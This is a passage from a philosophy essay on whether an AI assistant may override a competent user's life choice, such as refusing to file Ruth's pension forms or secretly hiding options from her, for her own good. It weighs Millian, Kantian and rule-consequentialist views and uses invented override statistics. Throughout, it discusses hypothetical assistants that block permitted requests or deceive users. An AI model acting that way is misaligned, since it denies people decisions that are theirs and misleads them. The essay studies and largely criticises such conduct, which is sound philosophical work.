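The argument from practice is contingent too, because the value of practice is one more effect that an assistant can include in D, the difference an override makes to a person's wellbeing. Suppose the shop would leave Ruth half a point worse off on a ten-point scale for six years, a total loss of three points. Suppose also that running it would sharpen her judgment enough to make her 0.1 points better off in each of the next twenty years, a gain of two points. The assistant should then still stop her. If the yearly gain were 0.2 points, the total gain would be four points, and the assistant should file the forms. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but someone could in principle find out, and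 the answer would differ between people.

The argument is also weakest in the cases the contingency objection describes. Unlike an assistant that made every decision for someone, one that overrode a single decision in a thousand would leave her with nearly all her practice in choosing. McCord's woman with the car, by contrast, is in danger because she relies on the engine every time. Turner similarly argues that Mill's educative argument could hardly justify more than a general presumption against interference.

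Mill also wanted people to try things because others learn from them. He called for "experiments in living", and thought that a free society has as many possible sources of improvement as it has people. Ruth's shop may fail in a way that teaches the next fabric seller something. Assistants' forecasts also depend on such experiments, because they come from records of what happened to people who made unusual choices. If assistants stopped everyone whose plans looked unpromising, they would soon have little fresh evidence about such plans. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's recent book on liberalism, finds a tension between his support for such experiments and a behavioural economics in which the state works out what is good for citizens.

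This reason does protect some bad choices, but only because other people benefit from Ruth's loss, so it gives her no claim of her own to decide. It also stops applying once enough fabric shops have failed for people to learn from them. Together, practice and experiment give the assistant reason to file Ruth's forms if the predicted loss is small, but not if it is large.

### Choosing as part of a good life

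In the title of chapter 3, Mill calls individuality one of the elements of wellbeing. If that is right, choosing her own life is part of what makes Ruth's life go well, in addition to its effects. Mill writes that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best because "it is his own mode", not because the plan itself is better.

This passage requires less of a person than the competence view does. On Turner's reading, Ruth has to be a better judge than anyone else who might decide, so a sufficiently good machine displaces her. Here she needs only a tolerable amount of sense, so she would still qualify however much an assistant's forecasts improved.

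A predictor that chooses for someone cannot give them the good of having chosen their own life. A ghostwriter can give a man a better memoir than he would have written, but cannot make him its author. Similarly, an assistant that keeps Ruth at the appointments desk may give her a more comfortable life, but not one she chose. If it hid the cheaper premises from her, she might believe she had chosen that life, but she would still have lost this good. This reason therefore counts the secret override as a loss to her, which a measure of felt choice alone would not.

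People seem to value deciding for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment designed to separate that value from the value of better results. Participants could keep a decision or hand it to another participant, and had to state the least effort they would require from the other person before handing it over. At that threshold, the two options should be worth the same to them. The researchers then turned the possible payoffs from each option into lotteries with no decision attached, and asked the same people what each lottery was worth. Most people valued the delegation lottery more highly, which means they had required better terms for delegating than the money alone justified. They were in effect giving up money to keep the decision.

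*On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis, used experiments to study how people value decision rights and why. People who valued these rights for their own sake tended to have a stronger preference for self-determination and, when they stood to lose money, a stronger preference for others not to interfere. Aversion to paternalism was not a significant motive. Participants apparently wanted to make the decision themselves and did not particularly mind that someone else might be acting for their good.

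That result fits the idea that choosing is a good in itself better than the idea that people resent being looked after. It is not proof, because people can want things that add nothing to their lives, and decisions about modest sums in a laboratory are very different from a decision to leave a career. Also, if participants give up only a limited amount of money to keep a decision, then for them a large enough gain would outweigh keeping it.

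The invented example from earlier shows how much such a good could protect people. In it, an override lowers the average user's wellbeing by 0.3 points, and D has a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the company's questionnaire left out the value of having chosen, which is worth another 0.3 points to everyone. The predictor with a correlation of 0.6 would then override 2.3% of users instead of 15.9%, and a perfect predictor would still override 11.5%. Having chosen would need to be worth about 1.6 points on the ten-point scale, for every user and every decision, before a perfect predictor would override fewer than one user in ten thousand.

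That is too much for most decisions. Few people would accept such a loss in life satisfaction just to choose their own pension provider. Accepting it is more reasonable when the choice is of an occupation, a partner or a religion, which shape much of a person's life. Mill's phrase about laying out one's existence suggests decisions of that size, and Ruth's is one of them. Judged by this reason alone, the assistant should probably file her forms, even if the forecast is fairly bad.

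The case for filing is now much stronger, but it still depends on weighing reasons. The good of choosing does not depend on the assistant being unable to predict the result, so the forecast can no longer remove the reason to defer, though it can still outweigh it. A defender could avoid this by reading Mill literally, so that a person's own way of living is always best, whatever it leads to. But then a man who chooses heroin has a better life than he would have had if someone had prevented him from trying it, which is very hard to believe if wellbeing includes anything besides choosing for oneself.

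### Giving liberty absolute weight

Riley defends a version of Mill in which nothing can outweigh the liberty to choose. He keeps a form of utilitarianism but changes what it is supposed to maximise.

Riley starts from a distinction in Mill's *System of Logic*. A general name applies to each member of a group, as "soldier" applies to Jones and to Smith. A collective name applies only to all of them together, as "the 76th regiment" does. Riley takes "general happiness" to be a general name, so maximising it means making each person as happy as they are capable of being, rather than producing the largest total. On this reading, general happiness increases only if at least one person becomes happier and nobody becomes less happy, so making one person miserable for the majority's comfort cannot increase it.

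That alone would not help Ruth, since the assistant wants to increase her own happiness. Riley therefore follows the economist Amartya Sen in counting the action and the way someone came to choose it as part of an outcome, along with the consequences. "Ruth keeps her pension because she decided to" and "Ruth keeps her pension because the assistant stopped her" are then different outcomes, even if her bank balance is the same. Everyone has a right to choose among their own self-regarding actions by their own standards, and other people have a duty not to interfere coercively, even when they are right about what would be better.

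The right to run one's own life gets its weight from Mill's doctrine that some pleasures are higher in quality than others. Riley interprets a difference in quality as an infinite difference, so no amount of a lower pleasure equals even a little of a higher one. He thinks the highest pleasure relevant here is security, the feeling that comes from living in a society that enforces everyone's basic rights, including this one. Comfort, money and relief from worry are lower pleasures when they conflict with security.

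One can picture this as a ranking by two scores, in which the second matters only when the first is tied. The first score is security in one's rights and the second is everything else. Overriding Ruth lowers the first score, so it ranks below leaving her to choose, however much it would raise the second and even if the assistant is certain that the shop will fail.

Mill's ranking of the pleasure of secure rights as higher in kind gives choice stronger protection than his other reasons do. On this ranking, no actual or conceivable forecast would justify overriding a person's choice, so it answers both the practical and the modal versions of the contingency objection. It still depends on a factual claim about human psychology, that this pleasure is higher in kind. Rawls lets moral principles rest on general facts of this kind, provided that they are true.

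It is unclear whether this claim is true. According to Riley, Mill explained higher pleasures by mental chemistry, in which simple feelings, beliefs and desires combine into a sentiment with new properties, as hydrogen and oxygen combine into water. Mill admitted that experience had not yet established this hypothesis. Riley replies that nobody has disproved it and that critics have offered only intuitions against it. That is weak support for a claim that has to carry infinite weight, especially since Riley also accepts that people used to secure rights may stop feeling any pleasure in them.

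The theory also gives up much of what attracts people to utilitarianism. A standard utilitarian can compare any two outcomes by adding up how well people fare. Mill, as Riley reads him, cannot accept even the smallest loss of security to prevent any amount of ordinary suffering, so Arneson's cases, in which a trivial interference prevents a disaster, count fully against his view. If a competent man is about to make a decision that will ruin forty years of his life, he has an absolute right not to have the assistant force him to wait even an hour.

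Uncertainty makes this worse. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that a user with a high fever is delirious and so not covered by the liberty principle. If violating a competent person's right is infinitely worse than any ordinary harm, the 1% chance that she is competent outweighs the near certainty that she will hurt herself, and the assistant must do as she says. Riley could avoid this by adding a threshold of confidence, or by ranking the protection of delirious people equally with the liberty of competent ones. He would then need to say where the threshold lies or how to settle conflicts between protection and liberty, which would bring back some of the weighing.

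Riley's theory also has difficulty with secret overrides. His right protects people against coercion, and hiding the cheaper premises does not coerce Ruth, so he would have to extend it to deception. The right also gets its weight from people's feeling of security, but Ruth never learns what the assistant did and feels as secure as before. Riley can reply that his outcomes include the action itself, so the violation counts even if she feels nothing. But then part of its badness is not anyone's loss of pleasure, and it is unclear how the theory can still measure everything by pleasure, as Mill did.

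If Riley's premises hold, the assistant should file Ruth's forms whatever it predicts. His account comes closer than Mill's other reasons to answering the objection that wellbeing is the wrong reason for deferring, because the assistant acts out of respect for her right and not because the shop will do her good. Yet for Riley, the right matters so much only because secure rights give people pleasure. Ruth might reasonably think that the pension would be hers to spend even if nobody took pleasure in that security, and a utilitarian, even one as unusual as Riley's Mill, cannot agree with her.

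## Kantian reasons that do not depend on outcomes

Riley's version of Mill protects Ruth's choice absolutely, but only because secure rights give people an especially valuable kind of pleasure. Philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant instead think that others owe Ruth deference because she is a competent adult with her own life to run. In their view, a prediction of how well she will run it is the wrong kind of reason for stopping her.

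Property works in a similar way. Suppose a woman owns a piano she never plays, and the gifted boy next door, who has none, would get far more out of it. His parents still may not take it without her permission, however accurately someone could forecast how much he would benefit. They can tell her about the boy and ask for it. On the Kantian view, the assistant can likewise show Ruth its forecast and argue with her, but the decision about her pension is hers.

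### Kant on benevolent rule

In his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, Kant states the idea as a principle for governments. He holds that no one may force others to be happy according to his own conception of their welfare, and that each person may seek happiness as he sees fit, provided he leaves others the same freedom. A government that looked after its people as a father looks after his children would be "the greatest conceivable despotism". Its subjects would have to rely on the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness to want them to be happy at all.

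Kant has two arguments against paternalism, and only the second answers the contingency objection. The first is that people hold conflicting and changeable ideas of happiness, so no general law can rest on it. This works well against a legislature but less well against an assistant that has read Ruth's messages for years and could work from her own idea of happiness. The second is that paternal rule takes away its subjects' standing as people with rights, however well the ruler treats them, and better information about them does not restore it. If the assistant files Ruth's forms only while its forecast is favourable, she depends on its approval just as Kant's subjects depend on the ruler's kindness.

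In the *Doctrine of Virtue* (1797), Kant applies a similar idea to private life. He says we can do good to others only according to their concept of happiness, not our own, except with young children and the insane. This principle alone would let the assistant stop Ruth if the shop would make her unhappy by her own standards. Kant's earlier essay rules this out, because a right to seek happiness as one sees fit covers the means a person chooses as well as the end.

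Kant thought that only men who were their own masters should vote. This excluded women, servants and shop assistants, so Ruth would have had no say in making the law. But he held that every member of a state, as a human being, has the freedom to pursue their own happiness.

### Modern versions

Joel Feinberg's doctrine of personal sovereignty reaches a similar conclusion, although he criticised Kant. Arneson reports that Feinberg thought Kant was wrong to locate human dignity in abstract features that all people share, because he believed it lies at least partly in each person's individuality. For Feinberg, the life that someone endangers by his own rashness "belongs to him and to no one else". For that reason alone, the decision about what to do with it must be his, for better or worse, where the interests of others are not directly involved.

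Feinberg developed this view for the criminal law, holding that harm people bring on themselves by a sufficiently voluntary choice is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. He accepted taxes meant to discourage smoking, and Arneson finds no clear answer in his work on whether one private person may lie to another for her own good. Applying Feinberg's view to an assistant therefore extends it, though his general remarks about sovereignty favor doing so.

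Other versions rely on Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on some other reason. Van Oosterum uses Raz's example of Ann, a banker who has to decide about an investment at the end of an exhausting day. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own judgment of the investment, though it is not evidence that the investment is bad. She therefore does not weigh her tiredness against the expected profit, and a larger expected profit would not override it.

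The philosopher David Enoch applies this to paternalism. On his account, Ruth's autonomy gives others a reason not to act on the fact that stopping her would do her good. The assistant can believe that the shop will fail without wronging her, but it would wrong her by acting on that belief to stop her.

Groll makes a similar claim about a person's will in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012). Van Oosterum describes Groll's example of a doctor who treats a patient's refusal of an operation as one factor in working out what would be good for the patient. The patient may reasonably be annoyed, even if the doctor ends up not operating, because he meant his refusal to settle the matter. Groll calls a will substantively decisive if it happens to outweigh everything else, and structurally decisive if it makes the patient's good irrelevant to what the doctor may do. He thinks a competent person's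 will should be structurally decisive.

An assistant that follows the wellbeing ground treats Ruth as this doctor treats the patient. It lowers its estimate of D both because her decision is evidence about what suits her and because she would be angry. It may end up filing her forms, but it makes the decision itself and uses her decision and her anger only as evidence.

Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, argues that competent people have a right that no one else act solely, or overridingly, for their good without their authorisation. In his example, Fatima loves loud concerts, and her doctors warn that she may lose her hearing. Her friend Rob violates her property rights if he hides her car keys to keep her at home, but not if she was going to take his car and he hides his own keys. Groll thinks Rob wrongs her in both cases, because he acts for her good without due concern for whether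 she wants him to.

The case with Rob's own keys is the more useful one for software. On Groll's view, it matters why an assistant declines a task, even though a company might say that its assistant can decline any task, just as Rob can keep his car at home. The assistant may refuse to file Ruth's forms because a signature is missing, but not simply because it thinks the shop would be bad for her.

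The right Groll proposes seems to rule out surprise parties and presents, since people also give these for someone else's good. He replies that the giver normally has implicit authorisation. People in close relationships have some leeway to look after each other, and students authorise a professor to require drafts they would rather not write. Ruth has presumably given her assistant enough implicit authority to remind her of a tax deadline unasked. But it is hard to see how that authority could extend to stopping her after she had heard its advice and told it to go ahead.

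In *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)*, Parry (2026) explicitly compares people's control over their own good to their control over property. According to a summary by LSE (2026), where he teaches, he argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and possessions, and that someone who tries to benefit them without adequately consulting their will is trespassing.

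Van Oosterum explains an earlier version of Parry's view, on which using a person's good means justifying an action by saying that it benefits her. Just as consent can make an otherwise wrong touch permissible, a competent refusal can rule out a benefit as a justification. If Ruth tells the assistant to leave her interests out of it, "it would be good for her" no longer counts in favour of withholding the forms.

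Enoch thinks paternalism is wrong because of the reason that moves the paternalist, and it is unclear whether a program is moved by reasons at all. Parry's version avoids this difficulty. The company that makes the assistant can ask whether anything besides Ruth's own good justifies blocking her. If nothing does, it should not build an assistant that blocks her.

### A certain forecast

Suppose the forecast improves until the assistant is certain that Ruth will be worse off with the shop. The case for stopping her is then very clear on the wellbeing ground, but on the Kantian view the assistant should still file the forms, because doubt about the forecast was never its reason for filing them.

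The assistant's certainty does change the advice it owes her. It should tell her how sure it is and give her a way to check, such as its record on earlier forecasts. If it softened the warning to spare her feelings, it would fail to inform her.

A perfect forecast may also affect whether Ruth's choice is voluntary. Suppose she believes the forecast and wants the shop anyway, because she would rather run it for five years than have a comfortable old age. She has made no mistake about the facts, so the Kantian view clearly protects her. If she instead thinks the forecast is wrong, she is making a factual mistake, and Feinberg holds that mistakes make a choice less voluntary. But anyone who rejects a perfect forecast is mistaken, so if every such mistake cancelled the right to decide, the right would protect only people who believed the forecast.

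A defender can distinguish between kinds of mistake. Someone who shakes white poison on her dinner, thinking it is salt, has not chosen to risk her life. Ruth, by contrast, has seen, understood and rejected the evidence that the shop will fail. Rejecting evidence after considering it is part of judging for oneself, and a right to do so would be worth very little if it excluded bad judgments. This answer is convincing in Ruth's case, but less so when a person's life is at stake.

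The Kantian view also treats secret overrides as worse than open ones, whereas the wellbeing ground prefers them. If Ruth's anger was never what made an override wrong, sparing her that anger gains little, and hiding the cheaper premises from her adds a deception that leaves her unable to object. In a master's thesis, *Libertarian Paternalism and the Authority Of The Autonomous Person*, Koepke (2013) similarly argues that Thaler and Sunstein's nudges subordinate a person's will to her wellbeing even though they leave her options open.

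### Asking in advance

Suppose that in January Ruth told the assistant not to file the forms to cash in her pension before she was 60, even if she insisted. In June, at 58, she insists that it file them.

On the Kantian view, this can reverse the verdict, because if the assistant now holds the forms back, it is carrying out her own decision. Sovereignty in Feinberg's sense includes the power to make commitments, so a person's past voluntary choice can limit what she may rightfully demand now.

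If anti-paternalism is grounded in wellbeing, her instruction matters only through its effects. Suppose the shop would lower her wellbeing by 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, and her anger at being stopped would lower it by 0.3. D is then −0.1, so the assistant files the forms. If she is less angry because she asked to be stopped, and her anger lowers her wellbeing by only 0.1, D becomes 0.1 and the assistant stops her. A soothing message that calmed her by the same amount would have changed the assistant's decision just as her consent did.

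| What the assistant is certain of | What Ruth said in January | Wellbeing ground | Kantian view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop will make her worse off than stopping her would | Nothing | Stops her | Files the forms |
| The shop will make her worse off than stopping her would | Stop me | Stops her | Stops her |
| The shop will make her better off than stopping her would | Stop me | Files the forms | Stops her, if the instruction still binds |

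The last row shows that the Kantian view can also give worse results when it permits an override. Ruth may have given the instruction only because she feared losing her savings. A sensible assistant would tell her that the danger has passed and ask whether she wants to cancel. If the instruction allowed her to cancel, the assistant would then file the forms.

Both decisions are Ruth's, but the earlier one would be easier to respect if she gave a reason, set an end date, and said what she must do to cancel it, such as wait thirty days. She would then have settled in advance when the later decision counts.

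Kant argues that no one can contract to have only duties and no rights, because the contract would remove the right to make contracts and so cancel itself. An instruction to block one transaction is nothing like such a contract, but an instruction to run Ruth's whole life from now on and ignore all her objections comes close. Feinberg, by contrast, thinks people can waive nearly all their rights over their own lives, even far into the future.

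Predicted gratitude is not consent, even if the assistant knows that Ruth will thank it in three years for blocking the shop. Arneson illustrates Feinberg's view with young adults who choose to smoke even though they know that older smokers tend to regret it. Their later regret does not make the present choice any less theirs, so it gives nobody permission to stop them. A clause in a company's terms of service that lets the assistant act in users' best interests would not give permission either. If agreeing to a page that few people read counted as authorisation, the company could remove the right from everyone at once.

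### High stakes and slight interference

Arneson charges that an absolute right is fanatical when the stakes are high and the interference is slight. This charge is hardest to answer in his example of Tom, a competent young man who wants to end his life because of a bitter disappointment, perhaps that someone else adopted the rabbit he wanted. Tom knows he would get over it but has no interest in doing so. Feinberg's view seems to require others to let him go ahead.

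Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, quotes Feinberg's insistence that "there is no such thing as a 'trivial interference' with personal sovereignty". This may help in Ruth's case but not in Tom's, because even if restraining him is a serious interference, his whole life is at stake.

A better reply is that the right need not be absolute. Groll argues that paternalism towards competent adults always wrongs them, and leaves open whether something else can justify it. Van Oosterum gives the example of someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend because a stranger has been hit by a car. This person wrongs the friend but does the right thing. Similarly, Tom's friends could wrong him by restraining him, but be right to do it and owe him an explanation afterwards.

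Van Oosterum thinks philosophers who use exclusionary reasons cannot say this. On Parry's earlier account, Tom's refusal disables the fact that restraint would be good for him, and nothing else justifies restraining him. Enoch and the earlier Groll let that fact remain a reason but forbid acting on it. If the prohibition always holds, Tom's friends must let him die. If a strong enough reason can defeat it, it is just another weighty reason to be balanced against the rest. Raz himself saw that exclusionary reasons would lose their distinctiveness if they had to compete in weight with the reasons they exclude.

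One solution is to limit which reasons the right excludes. Raz describes Colin, who promises his wife that he will base decisions about their son's education only on the son's interests. The promise excludes Colin's own convenience as a reason, but not justice to other people. Ruth's right could similarly exclude her comfort and income as reasons for interference, but not her survival.

Van Oosterum finds this arbitrary and asks why excruciating pain should not count if death does. A Kantian has some reason for the distinction, because the right protects a person's capacity to set her own ends, and death destroys it. But Arneson warns against placing too much value on that capacity. He describes a dying patient who can still do crosswords but suffers severe pain that drugs do not relieve. If nothing could outweigh the value of her capacity to reason, it would be wrong for her to end her life,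 and Arneson finds that conclusion impossible to believe. An exception for saving lives would therefore have to leave out cases like hers.

Arneson also objects that anti-paternalism is an ideology for people who choose well. They hardly ever gain from interference, while people who choose badly sometimes would, and people who choose badly are more often badly off already. If a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off, this counts heavily against a rule that leaves everyone alone. An assistant that defers to users can still spend longer explaining a risk to a user who finds it hard to follow, or suggest that she sleep on the decision. That would reduce the inequality but not remove it, since some people would still reject good advice, and a Kantian has to accept that loss.

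### Human irrationality

Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, argues that respect for autonomy rests on the belief that people are pre-eminently rational, and that psychology and behavioural economics show this belief to be false in many situations. If a man is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, and will not listen, she would pull his arm away. She thinks many ordinary situations are essentially the same. She would ban cigarettes, because education doesn't solve the problem. When she wrote, about a fifth of American adults still smoked, though most of them probably wished they didn't.

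Conly considers several proposed limits on paternalism, such as allowing it only when a choice is involuntary or a person is incompetent. She rejects them because the distinctions they rely on are all matters of degree. The only limit she accepts is a comparison of costs and benefits, including the psychological burden of interference. This limit is very nearly the wellbeing ground, so the contingency objection applies directly to her position, and she would accept its conclusion.

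The man with the antifreeze wants a sports drink and is about to get something else, so stopping him fits Conly's stated aim of helping people end up where they themselves want to be. Ruth, however, may want the shop more than the satisfaction the assistant would save for her. In that case she is pursuing her goal rationally, and Conly's evidence gives no reason to interfere. The evidence does apply if Ruth is deceiving herself about her chances, but a Kantian can reply that authority over one's own life requires only the basic ability to understand options and choose among them. Most people who make predictable mistakes with money have that ability, so they keep that authority, just as people who maintain a house badly still own it.

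Conly also explains why her view doesn't lead to rule by experts. Everyone shares the same weaknesses, so no group can claim power over the rest, and she wants elected governments to pass the laws. The point about shared weaknesses would not apply to an assistant that lacked them. Her remaining safeguards are democratic control and the harms of misuse, and democratic control is missing when a private assistant decides on its own about one person's pension.

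### Whether a person's good can count for nothing

Feinberg says the anti-paternalist must treat a person's own good as an invalid reason for interference. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, takes this to mean that the reason has no influence on whether the act is right, not even as a tiebreaker.

He objects with a case about a stunt. Stopping the performer would violate her liberty, but it would also protect her health and remove a small risk to a passer-by who has not agreed to it. Suppose the reason to respect her liberty has a strength of 10, the risk to the passer-by 8, and her own health 3. The reasons for stopping her then outweigh the reason against, 11 to 10. If her health counts for nothing, the balance is 10 to 8 in favor of letting her go ahead. This is strange because the performer may agree that her health is a valid reason of exactly that strength,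 and object only because she thinks people exaggerate the danger to the passer-by.

Parry's idea of a power offers an answer here that Feinberg's general rule does not. If people control how others use their good, they can allow some uses and refuse others. A performer who accepts that her health should count has arguably not excluded it. The balance would return to 10 to 8 only if she said "leave my health out of this," and then she would have removed the 3 herself.

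Grill's other case is harder. It adapts Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. Grill's walker is calm, intelligent and well informed, but she has made a small error about the bridge's strength and will almost certainly die if she crosses. She wants to live. Grill thinks that anti-paternalists would have to let her cross, and that this is clearly wrong. One can answer, as Mill did, that she does not want to fall into the river, but the same answer would apply to Ruth, who does not want to go bankrupt.

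The two cases differ in how much of the person's own plan depends on the error. The walker wants to get to the other side, and the bridge will not take her there, so if she is stopped she has to take a detour. Ruth wants to run a shop, and she will run one, at least for a while. Stopping her would take away the thing she chose, and she has no other way to get it. This difference supports a narrow exception for cases where someone's error defeats her own purpose and a brief interference gives her time to find out. The exception would also let an assistant delay a transfer for an hour if it thought the user had mistyped the account number, but it would not justify holding back Ruth's forms.

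### Whether competence makes the reply contingent too

Critics can also raise the contingency objection against the Kantian reply. The reply protects only competent people, and people can lose their competence. If Ruth developed severe dementia, the assistant would no longer owe her the same deference, so this protection also depends on facts that could change.

The reply does depend on a fact, but only on a fact about Ruth, which is that she can read figures, ask about rent and make up her mind. A better forecaster could defeat the wellbeing argument for leaving her free to choose, but it would not make her any less able to do these things.

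Feinberg's own account weakens this answer, because he requires a more voluntary choice when the possible harm is greater. Grill points out that a person's good then influences the verdict indirectly. Suppose voluntariness runs from 0 to 100 and Ruth's choice scores 70. If a loss of one point of wellbeing requires a score of 50, she is free to choose. If a better forecast shows that she will lose five points, and that requires 80, she is no longer free to choose, even though nothing about her has changed. To avoid this, a defender has to cap the standard at a level that an ordinary adult can reach by hearing the warning, understanding it and taking some time.

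The assistant also needs to judge competence without relying on the decision in dispute. If it treated Ruth's choice of a failing shop as proof that she couldn't choose, the protection would disappear whenever she needed it. Confusion about the date, or forgetting yesterday's conversation, would be better evidence. Begon warns that mistrust of certain groups can influence where people set the threshold for competence, and that soft paternalism, which permits interference only with involuntary choices, can then become a pretext for overriding voluntary ones.

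Grill raises a further problem about people just below the threshold. A fourteen-year-old values running her own life, yet her parents may permissibly weigh her liberty against her good. He asks why the same weighing should become improper for adults, when decision-making ability grows gradually. He thinks something is wrong with a view on which a tiny improvement in someone's decision-making can turn an overwhelmingly justified interference into an overwhelmingly unjustified one.

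An inheritance that trustees manage for a child has the same feature. The child's financial sense improves slowly, but she gains control of the money on a particular day, and after that the trustees' better judgment gives them no claim to it. The date is somewhat arbitrary, but control has to pass at some point if she is ever to have it. Grill would object that a moral right cannot rest on a legal date. That is fair, but the example shows that authority can pass all at once even though ability develops gradually.

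### A right that yields above a threshold

Most people who reject an absolute right will want a middle position. On one version, a person's good is no reason to override her until the expected gain passes a high threshold, above which it can justify the override. In ordinary weighing, even small expected gains count a little.

The invented population from earlier, in which an override leaves the average user 0.3 points worse off, shows how much protection this gives. Suppose the assistant may override a user only if it expects her to gain more than one point.

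| Correlation of the predictor with D | Overrides per million users, no threshold | Overrides per million users, threshold of one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 159,000 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 252,000 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 274,000 | 4,700 |

The threshold protects nearly everyone, but the number of overrides still rises as the predictor improves. Moving from the weakest of these predictors to the perfect one multiplies overrides by more than 600 with the threshold, but less than doubles them without it.

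So the contingency objection returns, but only for people who would gain a lot from being overridden. If Ruth would gain half a point from an override, a perfect predictor would place her below the threshold, and she would be left alone. Only a mistaken forecast could put her above it, so better prediction makes her freedom safer. Someone who would gain three points is free only until a system can predict that gain. The explanatory version of the objection also fails below the threshold, because the assistant files Ruth's forms out of respect for her right, not because it approves of the shop.

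The threshold's position is hard to justify. Van Oosterum says such thresholds are most appealing when they are vague, but a company would have to give its assistant a definite instruction. A sharp line also brings back Grill's jumps, since it would protect a user with an expected gain of 0.99 from interference but not one with 1.01. Grill suggests that anti-paternalists instead use a sliding scale, on which a person's good counts for more as her choice becomes less voluntary. Someone could also let it count for more as the stakes rise. That would remove the jump, but every improvement in the forecast would then slightly strengthen the case for interfering with everybody, including Ruth.

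Van Oosterum also thinks that a threshold set by outsiders conflicts with the purpose of these views, which is to leave such matters to the person herself. That suggests letting users set their own thresholds. Ruth could tell the assistant never to stop her, or to stop her only if her life were in danger. The company would still need a default for users who hadn't chosen one. A high default, allowing only brief interference to prevent death or something comparable, would cover Tom and the woman on the bridge without affecting decisions about pensions, jobs or marriages.

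### What evidence about wellbeing is still for

Someone who accepts the Kantian reply can still use the research on wellbeing to learn how the assistant can defer to Ruth well, though not whether it should defer to her. The assistant could tell her bluntly that her plan is foolish, or it could explain the figures and acknowledge why she wants the shop. Both approaches leave the decision to her. If trials found that people understood the second kind of warning better, or felt less pressured by it, the company should use it.

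Trials could also show how many warnings people want before they find them a nuisance, or whether people regretted asking an assistant to stop the warnings. The assistant could then share these findings with users who are considering the same request.

Suppose the company also tested a version that secretly overrode people, and its users turned out happiest of all. If anti-paternalism rests on wellbeing, this would be a reason to give that version to everyone. On the Kantian view, the company could publish the result and offer the version to anyone who wanted it, with a plain description of what it does, so that Ruth could choose whether to use it.

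## Rules of deference adopted for their results

Someone who rejects Kantian rights and cares only about results can still want an assistant that never overrides competent users. A bank may forbid its cashiers to pay out money without proof of identity, even to a customer they recognise. In that case the rule only wastes the customer's time. The bank keeps it because cashiers who could waive the check would sometimes get it wrong, and because customers like to know that nobody can talk a cashier into handing over their savings.

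A company could adopt a deference policy for similar reasons. Its assistant would then file Ruth's pension forms despite predicting that the fabric shop will make her worse off. The company could accept this prediction and still keep the policy if it thought its users as a whole do better when the assistant never overrides anyone because of such predictions.

### Judging rules instead of acts

Consequentialists judge things by their results. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, explains why hardly any of them advise people to calculate the expected results of every act. People often don't know all their options or what each might lead to. Finding out can take more time and effort than the decision is worth, as when someone spends months choosing between two cheap bicycles. People also make mistakes, often in their own favour. If everyone knew that others would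 lie, steal or break a promise whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best, people would spend much of their effort protecting themselves and would hardly cooperate.

Most of these problems are smaller for an assistant, because it already has its forecast about Ruth and, in the example, has no interests of its own that could distort the result. People's need to know what others will do remains, and it is also the most disputed reason on Hooker's list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) reports that some writers, including the economist John Harsanyi, thought trust would break down among people who judged case by case, while the philosophers Peter Singer and David Lewis thought it would not.

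Rule-consequentialism defines right and wrong in terms of rules. On Hooker's version, an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one with the greatest expected value if people in general internalised it, that is, made it part of their own motives. His code forbids assault, theft, promise-breaking and lying. It requires people to look after their families and friends and to help others up to a point, and its rule to prevent disasters overrides the others. The code does not list a ban on overriding people for their own good, but one could apply the same test to it.

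Because the test adds up all the results, a rule that usually leads to the best act can still do less good than another rule. Hooker compares a procedure that leads to 990 ideal acts and ten disasters with one that leads to a thousand acts that each fall slightly short of the best. The second may do more good in total. An assistant that overrode a thousand people's choices, helping 990 and ruining ten, could likewise do worse than one that overrode none.

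The test also counts the effects a rule has on people just by being in force. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, quoted in the encyclopedia, remarks that merely thinking about a set of rules might reassure people and so make them happier. A company comparing policies therefore has to include their effects on users whom the assistant would never have overridden.

### When most exceptions would be mistakes

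Dworkin thought that utilitarian arguments could support only a presumption against paternalism, because interference sometimes helps. Sartorius (1972), examining Mill's principle in *Enforcement of Morality*, gives utilitarians a way to defend an absolute ban. Suppose that most interferences of a certain kind do harm, a few do good, and nobody can reliably pick out the good ones, so that most exceptions would be mistakes. People then do better under a rule without exceptions, even though they know it forbids some acts that would have helped.

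For example, if an assistant made 100 exceptions, and 60 lowered a user's wellbeing by one point while 40 raised it by one point, its users would lose 20 points in total. But whether most exceptions do harm is only a rough guide. If the 40 successes each raised wellbeing by two points, the exceptions would be worth making.

The assistant in the earlier invented example never meets Sartorius's condition. It overrides a user only if it expects her to gain, and it correctly discounts its forecasts for their unreliability. So even with a weak predictor, fewer than half of its overrides are mistakes.

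The condition applies to an overconfident assistant. Suppose its forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 with D, the effect of an override on a person's wellbeing, but it assumes the correlation is 0.9. It then overrides 25% of users, compared with 2.3% if it used the correct correlation. About 59% of those overrides are mistakes, and users end up 0.028 points worse off on average than if it always deferred.

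We should expect overconfidence in exactly these cases. A very bad forecast may come from a very bad plan or from a large forecasting error, so errors are more common among the cases that look like exceptions, and the assistant has to correct for this. Mistaken overrides are also hard to detect afterwards. If Ruth would have loved the shop, nobody can observe that once she is working at an appointments desk instead.

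An assistant also repeats its mistakes across users. A careers adviser who undervalues self-employment may discourage a few dozen clients a year, and the adviser in the next town may have the opposite prejudice. If an assistant with ten million users undervalued it, and 1% of them were planning to start a business, it could block 100,000 people. Each would lose no more than the client of an equally prejudiced adviser, but the mistake would be harder to discover because no similar people would have received different treatment. A mistaken policy of deference would also affect everybody, but users would still make different choices, and the results would show which plans worked.

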